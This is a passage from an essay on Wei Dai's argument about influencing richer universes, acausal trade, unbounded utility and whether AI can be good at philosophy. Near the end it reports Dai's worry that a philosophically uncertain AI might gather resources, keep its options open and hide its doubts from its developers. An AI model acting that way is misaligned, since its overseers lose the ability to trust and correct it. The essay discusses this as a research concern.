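The critic had another reason to think that Dai's ratio matters less than it seems. If acausal trade works, our descendants can exchange resources here for influence over whichever universes they care about. In a frictionless market, those resources are worth to us what others will give for them, whether or not we want to use them ourselves. The critic compared this to deciding how much to work, which depends on what your work will sell for rather than how much you want the product.

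A total utilitarian who cares only about vast universes would still want to keep our own from being wasted, because it would be all we had to trade with. What we could get in exchange would depend on the preferences of everyone who controls astronomical resources. The critic expected these preferences to be more varied than those in Dai's moral parliament, which is a reason not to dismiss small universes.

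Dai replied that the two were using different baselines. The critic took a future with acausal trade as the default and asked what else could improve on it, while Dai was comparing all influence over other universes, including trade, with simply creating worthwhile lives in this one. Dai wrote the essay for people who cared about the far future but had not considered such influence, and thought this included even the most sophisticated thinkers in effective altruism, such as Will MacAskill and Toby Ord. The market argument is compatible with Dai's claim that there is much more to gain elsewhere. It implies that we might gain it by looking after our own universe and trading, without having to escape from a simulation.

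*Universes can specialize*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, considers how such trade would affect our universe. It argues that each universe should produce whatever it has a comparative advantage in, meaning whatever it can make while giving up relatively little of other things.

Suppose that with one unit of resources, our universe can make 1 happy life or 10 diamonds, while a richer universe can make 1,000 happy lives or 100 diamonds. We want happy lives and its inhabitants want diamonds. Without trade, we make 1 life and they make 100 diamonds. Trade can help both sides, even though the richer universe is better at making both goods. If we use all our resources to make 10 diamonds, which we don't want ourselves, and they spend 5 percent of theirs on lives, there will be 50 lives and 105 diamonds.

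Wei Dai thinks that if people get acausal trade right, our universe would mostly end up full of whatever it is best at making. One reader did not see how anyone benefits from goods that nobody can deliver, and Dai agreed that the basic case requires people to care about things in universes they can never visit. There would also be no reason to trade if everyone ended up with the same preferences.

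The author also doubts that the market analogy is quite right. The parties might instead agree on a single set of goals that combines everyone's values, in which case comparative advantage might not matter. Some people might also want small structures in many universes, or a whole small universe for a particular purpose. Small universes that are poor at making most things could specialise in meeting such requests. But we couldn't charge much for anything that others in our universe could also supply. If Alice badly wants a particular QR code to exist here, competition would push the price down to the cost of making it.

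The author asked several experts about the thesis. Anthony DiGiovanni had the impression that people working on acausal trade already knew it and treated specialising as a default policy that other considerations might override. Emery Cooper thought it plausible that universes with different laws of physics should specialise a great deal, but also expected "compromise goods" to be important. Many value systems care about groups of complex minds, so the same minds could partly satisfy several value systems. A third expert had not fully considered the idea.

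### Pascal's mugging

In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises in return to use powers from outside our universe to help 3^^^3 people. If you count every life equally and without limit, you should hand over the wallet even though you don't believe the stranger, unless the probability that the promise is true is less than about one in 3^^^3, and it is hard to be that sure of anything.

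Dai was unsure whether the argument about richer universes is a form of Pascal's mugging. When we understand why we shouldn't pay the mugger, we might find similar reasons not to try to leave our simulation. Dai did not think this very likely, and pointed out that the essay's proposal is to put ourselves in a position to find out what we should do, not to do the equivalent of paying the mugger.

This is only a partial answer, since a mugger could also ask you to fund an investigation into the mugger's powers. Dai's case does have the advantage that nobody has to take a stranger's word that richer universes exist, and someone persuaded by Tegmark might think it fairly likely that they do. But the probability that anything we do will have a good effect on them could be tiny.

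Another commenter suspected that how much we care about something can't grow much faster than exponentially. You could test the mugger by asking them to control repeated coin tosses. If the results stay random, the mugger's credibility falls exponentially, so after enough tosses the drop would outweigh any promise whose value to you grows no faster than that. The commenter wondered whether this was too convenient. The test also wouldn't help much with a distant universe, where there may be nobody to test.

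### The trouble with unbounded value

If value has an upper bound, no promise can be worth more than the bound, so the mugger's offer isn't worth accepting when the probability that he'll deliver is small enough. *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* gives another reason to accept a bound. The argument uses a series of prizes in which you would always swap a prize for an even chance of the next one or nothing. For someone who counts lives without limit, universes with 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on happy lives form such a series, since half of 3 is more than 1 and half of 7 is more than 3.

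Now suppose a lottery has a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of the first prize, a 1/8 chance of the second, and so on. We can replace each prize with an even chance of the next prize or nothing, and "nothing" with an even chance of the first prize or nothing. Every replacement is an improvement. But the chance of nothing is still 1/2, the chance of the first prize is half of 1/2, or 1/4, and the chance of the second is half of 1/4, or 1/8. The new lottery is identical to the old one, so the lottery is better than itself.

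None of the prizes is infinite, so the problem arises even if every universe holds a finite number of lives. Avoiding it without accepting a bound on utility requires rejecting the principle that a lottery gets better when every possible outcome gets better. One option is to treat lotteries with infinite expected value as impossible to compare, but then adding a dollar to every outcome would not improve such a lottery. Another is to ignore very small probabilities, but then combining several lotteries can push a possibility below the threshold and reverse one's preference. The post suggests that people committed to unbounded utility might do best to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty.

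A bound has drawbacks too, as the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed with a closely related argument. Suppose someone repeatedly offers to multiply your prize by ten if you accept a 1 percent smaller chance of winning it, so that a chance of 50 percent would become 49.5 percent. Each trade looks good, but after 2,000 of them your chance of winning is about two in a billion. Beckstead and Thomas call it reckless to accept this result, and timid to refuse one of the trades however large the next prize. Someone whose values have an upper bound is timid. The only other option is to deny that preferring B to A and C to B commits you to preferring C to A.

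Uncertainty about our own universe may already be enough to cause the problem. In a later discussion, a defender of bounded utility guessed that there was at least a 5 percent chance that a civilization could compute almost without using up energy, and so support over 10^100 times as many lives as otherwise expected. The same person gave perhaps a 1 percent chance that such a civilization would also get exponential returns on the resources it gathered early, which might make rapid expansion urgent. Each possibility seems to outweigh the more modest ones, and there is always a larger one to consider. Another participant replied that errors in the computation would eventually limit these numbers, and that regions we can't affect shouldn't influence our choices.

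David Manheim and Anders Sandberg have argued more generally that the value our decisions can create is finite unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. We can reach only a limited amount of space, and that space can hold only a limited amount of information. This may solve the problem of unbounded value for a total utilitarian who considers only our universe and is confident about its physics. It doesn't settle Dai's question, because Dai wants to influence universes with different physics. Total utilitarians who take such universes seriously still lack a way to compare lotteries whose prizes have no upper limit.

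They also need a way to compare infinite totals, since some of the richer universes might support infinitely many lives. If a universe contains infinitely many happy and infinitely many miserable people, we can pair each happy person with a miserable one and get a total of zero. If we instead group two happy people with each miserable one, the same population has an infinite positive total. A measure can avoid this by giving people weights that add up to 1. But equal positive weights for infinitely many people would add up to infinity, so some lives must count for less than others.

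## What the argument asks of AI and of longtermists

Nobody today could find or influence a richer universe that depends on us, so Dai's practical advice is about preparing for a time when our descendants might try. If they misjudged their effects on another universe, no observation would reveal the mistake, so they couldn't learn from it.

*Beyond Astronomical Waste* mentions several mistakes our descendants might make. They might never think of influencing other universes, or might miscalculate the expected value of doing so. They might choose a poor way of escaping from a simulation or of affecting what happens outside it. They might also not know how to value what they find there, because our values concern things like people and happiness, and a universe with different laws might contain processes that only loosely resemble either. If our descendants had an independent 80 percent chance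 of getting each of these four things right, their chance of getting all four right would be 0.8^4, or about 41 percent. At 95 percent each, it would be about 81 percent.

Dai concluded that total utilitarians should care a great deal about our civilization's philosophical competence, its ability to correctly answer questions that no experiment can settle. The arrival of advanced AI was the best opportunity Dai could foresee to improve it. An AI that shares its users' values could still help them carry out a disastrous plan if none of them noticed the flaw. Dai therefore wanted AI's philosophical competence to keep pace with its other abilities, so that it could correct its users' philosophical errors instead of deferring to them.

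### Does the conclusion depend on other universes?

The critic who disputed Dai's value ratios agreed that we will miss most of the value of the future if we never reach philosophical maturity, but said this seemed true whether or not other universes matter. A utilitarian who cared only about our own universe would still need to discover the best way to arrange its matter.

Dai replied that some people think we already know enough to do well here, for example by filling the universe with a simulation based on Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Fun Theory" (ideas about what would make life in a utopia worth living), or by just abolishing suffering. Others expect us to learn whatever else we need without special effort. Dai found both views less plausible if the goal is to capture value from richer universes. The critic accepted this as a further argument but already thought the case was solid.

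So someone who rejects everything Dai says about simulators can still want AI to be good at philosophy. The essay should change the most minds among people who are confident they know what a good future in this universe looks like.

### Deferring to people who can learn

The critic also defended AI that defers to people. The critic had in mind people who are free to deliberate, learn and change themselves, and who could also build a wiser AI and put it in charge. An AI that forever obeyed people as they are now would preserve their mistakes, but the critic thought few researchers wanted this.

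Dai doubted that most people would use this freedom well if their AI was brilliant at most things but left philosophy to them. Human values may work badly in circumstances unlike those in which they developed. With the AI's help, people might explore ideas or ways of living that permanently corrupt their values. Dai compared this to an adversarial attack, in which someone finds an input that makes a machine-learning system fail, except that people would be attacking themselves. Those who avoided this might still stop learning too early and never feel the need for a wiser AI. Dai also worried about more immediate catastrophes, such as creating so much suffering that nothing later could make up for it.

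The critic pointed out that there are many ways to get people to do something they wouldn't choose, such as giving them an AI that defers to them about philosophy but not about how they should deliberate. Dai answered that how to deliberate is itself a difficult question in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it reaches answers. Dai would support the critic's version if it turned out to be easier or safer, but it did not seem very different.

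One difficulty with Dai's proposal is that the people who build the first advanced AIs will have to judge whether those AIs are good at philosophy, and Dai does not trust most people's judgement about philosophy.

The critic still did not see why early philosophical mistakes mattered so much compared with everything else that affects the future, and asked for a clear statement of the case, ideally with numbers. Dai promised to think about it, but added that it would be more motivating if other readers also said they couldn't follow the earlier explanations. The exchange ended without an estimate. In a more recent discussion, Dai was reluctant to give a number but claimed to be about as pessimistic as the philosopher Will MacAskill, who expects the future to achieve 5 to 10 percent of its potential value if we survive.

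Let p be the probability that we survive and q the share of the potential value that we then achieve, so that the expected share is p × q. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.05, raising q by one percentage point adds 0.008 to the expected share, which is 16 times the 0.0005 added by raising p by one point. But the critic could still object that Dai has not estimated how much q would rise if the first advanced AIs were better at philosophy.

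### What to do now

Dai's argument may change little about what longtermists should do today. Even someone who cares mostly about other universes has reason to prevent waste in this one, since we could trade its resources, as the critic pointed out, or use them to look for ways to influence the others. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed that the highest expected value probably lies beyond our universe, but thought we should keep humanity alive, improve its values and build safe AI in any case.

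In LessWrong's review of the best posts of 2018, one user wrote that Dai's post had become an important part of their thinking. They had once considered the subject dangerous to think about, since a philosophical mistake might doom the universe for a silly reason. They now thought that people with 21st-century brains should not act mainly to affect other universes, and should leave any negotiations to a "literal galaxy brain" that is confident in its philosophy. Until then, people could try to become agents that simulators would recognise as safe to make more powerful.

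*Implications of ECL*, a document about evidential cooperation in large worlds, also leaves most questions to the future. Our successors will know more about which other value systems exist, and they will decide what to do with the universe. Only irreversible mistakes are urgent. For example, people might make rash commitments to strengthen their bargaining position, and two sides that have each committed to taking most of a prize may both end up with nothing. People might also learn too much too early, which can undermine evidential cooperation. The author suggests that early AI systems should perhaps avoid the subject until both they and humans can handle it better.

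This fits badly with Dai's hopes for the first advanced AIs. An AI that avoids the subject can't correct its users' mistakes about it. Developers could improve the AI's philosophical reasoning in other areas first, but they would then have to judge when it was ready for this one.

The document recommends that people who mainly want to create good lives and people who mainly want to prevent suffering do more to help each other now. The author guesses that our decisions give us at least 10 percent as much evidence about what people with different values will do as about what people who share our values will do. The author infers that we should give the other side's values at least 10 percent of the weight we give our own.

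Human extinction from causes other than AI also becomes slightly less bad, because aliens might settle some of the space we leave empty. The author estimates that about a third of the space we could reach first would stay empty without us. If we gave alien values half the weight of our own, the loss from extinction would be 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2, or two thirds, of what we would otherwise have thought, so preventing it would still be very important.

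Brian Tomasik's argument about simulations that end early could have a larger effect. Suppose that for every copy of us outside a simulation, a million copies live in simulations that stop within a century. Relieving someone's pain today then helps in a million and one places, while a plan for the distant future can succeed in only one. The plan would have to do more than a million times as much good to be worth choosing. Colonizing a supercluster could easily meet that standard, but a donation with a one in a trillion chance of making the difference might not. Richer universes could run many more short simulations of us, but they would also make successful influence more valuable.

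Another commenter thought that Dai's argument would barely affect our actions in the short or medium term, apart from how we design AI. The problem would arise once a superintelligence understood the universe better than we could. Most people would let it use the energy of one unused star for philosophical calculations. Fewer would agree if it wanted to use 99.99 percent of the energy in every reachable galaxy for what looked like senseless waste. The commenter could only hope that few vastly important actions both require a lot of resources and are hard to justify to us.

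If Dai is right about how much richer universes could be worth, this hope may be in vain. People might lose far more than our universe could ever contain by refusing such a request, or lose everything they had for nothing by agreeing to it. They would have to decide without understanding the reasons if their AI always deferred to them, and would have no protection against its mistakes if it didn't. Leaving the decision to wiser successors is good advice only if we can tell which successors are wiser.

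### Dai's later worries about philosophy and AI

In November 2025, Dai included the possibility of influencing vastly larger universes in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of problems that Dai had tried to make clearer to others. Dai mainly wanted to reduce the chance that company leaders, officials and voters allow the development of superhuman AI without knowing that some of these problems exist.

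One reader put the problem of other universes among the "super-esoteric" ones that nobody needs to solve before building an aligned AI. This seems right for the questions of which universes to influence and how, since an aligned AI could help us answer them. But developers can't postpone the question of when an AI should challenge its users' philosophical views, because they will answer it one way or another when they train the AI.

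Dai has also complained that almost no professional philosophers work on alignment, and the only one Dai could name at the AI companies was Amanda Askell. Dai compared this to building a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. The situation may be worse than that, because philosophers still disagree about the basics of ethics, whereas physicists have settled theories to pass on. Six years earlier, Dai had published a list of problems in alignment that philosophers could work on. Several philosophers said they found it helpful, but Dai knew of nothing that had come of it.

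Some people expect obedient AI assistants to help us solve these problems by tracing the implications of every view. Dai replied that each argument has counterarguments, which have their own counterarguments, so the number of arguments grows exponentially. If each argument has three replies, there are 59,049 replies at the tenth step. Somebody has to judge which arguments to pursue, and philosophers who have read the same arguments still reach different conclusions. AI could also produce more philosophy than anyone has time to read, which would tempt people to let it draw the conclusions too.

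Dai would now prefer to pause AI development, and regards improving AI's philosophical competence as part of a fallback plan. Improving it might not be feasible in time, and might make AI more capable in general. It would also be much easier to make an AI *appear* competent than to make it competent, which would give people false confidence. One proponent of a later pause argued that a pause could do ten times as much good once AI could help with the hard problems. Dai answered that there could be more than one pause. Without an early one, AI might speed up science and persuasion much more than philosophy, which lacks the plentiful data and quick feedback used in training.

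In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai doubted that an AI could be both aligned and philosophically competent. Philosophers have not settled what values are or whether moral truths exist independently of us, so a competent philosopher should be uncertain about both. An AI with this uncertainty could not be sure that serving human values is right. It might prefer to gather resources and keep its options open until it knew more, as Dai thinks a wise human should. Training it to be loyal might suppress or distort its philosophical reasoning, or teach it to hide its doubts.

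A reader suggested dividing the work among AI systems. One could do philosophical research without any sense of itself as an agent, and others could use the results to follow instructions or make plans for people. This might remove the conflict between the researcher's loyalty and its conclusions. People would still have to decide whether to act on conclusions they couldn't check.

### Evidence on AI's philosophical judgement

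The pseudonymous author Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research group Forethought. The author gives roughly 60 percent odds that we could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks current models are better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than PhD students.

The author proposes, among other things, that philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning. The best AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. This requires each generation to recognise philosophy that is better than its own. Forethought's Fin Moorhouse doubts that this kind of self-evaluation works well enough. Developers might also select against moral conclusions that seem weird to humans, and so lock in something mediocre. They could easily reject Dai's conclusion about other universes this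 way, even if it is correct.

Another proposal, from Carl Shulman, is to train AIs with different approaches to reasoning, see which do best in fields where we can check the answers, and then ask those AIs about philosophy. This depends on how well skill in those fields carries over to philosophy. Hall and Myers (2026) observe in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that AI is now solving extremely complex open problems in mathematics at a remarkable rate. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a model in training can learn from clear feedback on whether its proof is correct.

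Models have done less well at judging research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked them to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had clear and confident preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Most models did about as well as chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though both were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. The models' scores are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. A reader on LessWrong also wondered whether the comparison was fair, since the models had no chance to discuss their answers.

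Other tests of research judgement have had mixed results. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI agents read a research area's literature up to 2025 and wrote over 90,000 proposals. These fell well short of the papers that human researchers published in 2026, and the agents' main weakness was turning a promising direction into a concrete approach. Hall and Myers found nearly the opposite in political economy, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to choose better questions.

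None of these studies tests philosophy. Researchers can eventually test a research proposal against evidence, but they may never be able to test a theory about how to value other universes.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) came closer in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected 951 critiques of arguments about ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind and other subjects, and rated each one by hand. One of the arguments tries to derive an "ought" from an "is". It concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline from the premises that Aunt Dahlia believes he ought to and that everything she believes is true.

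One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters scored it 0.05 or less out of 1, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. They much preferred a critique of the second premise, which implies that we ought to do whatever she thinks we ought to do. Claude Opus 4 gave the critique of the first premise 0.9 and called it excellent.

To compare models, Cooper and colleagues looked at pairs of critiques of the same argument. A model that ranked a pair differently from the main human rater received a penalty equal to the difference between that rater's two scores. GPT-5 did best, with an average penalty of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random answers. Newer models usually did better than older ones, but letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. The researchers guessed that models learn this kind of reasoning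 mainly from training on mathematics and programming, and that it does not carry over to philosophy. If so, that would be a problem for Shulman's plan.

*ArgBench* (2026), which combines 46 existing tests of skill with arguments, reports somewhat different results. Judging the quality of arguments was the hardest of the five skills for the models, but asking them to reason step by step worked best for that skill. Stronger models have appeared since Cooper and colleagues ran their tests, so the scores from those tests may understate what AI can do now.

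Tests like these are also limited because they treat human judgements as the correct answers. A model would lose points for noticing a flaw that all the raters had missed. Cooper and colleagues partly guarded against this by having their main rater re-examine her largest disagreements with the best models. Dai wants an AI that can tell careful philosophers when they are wrong, but a high score would still show only that it agrees with them.
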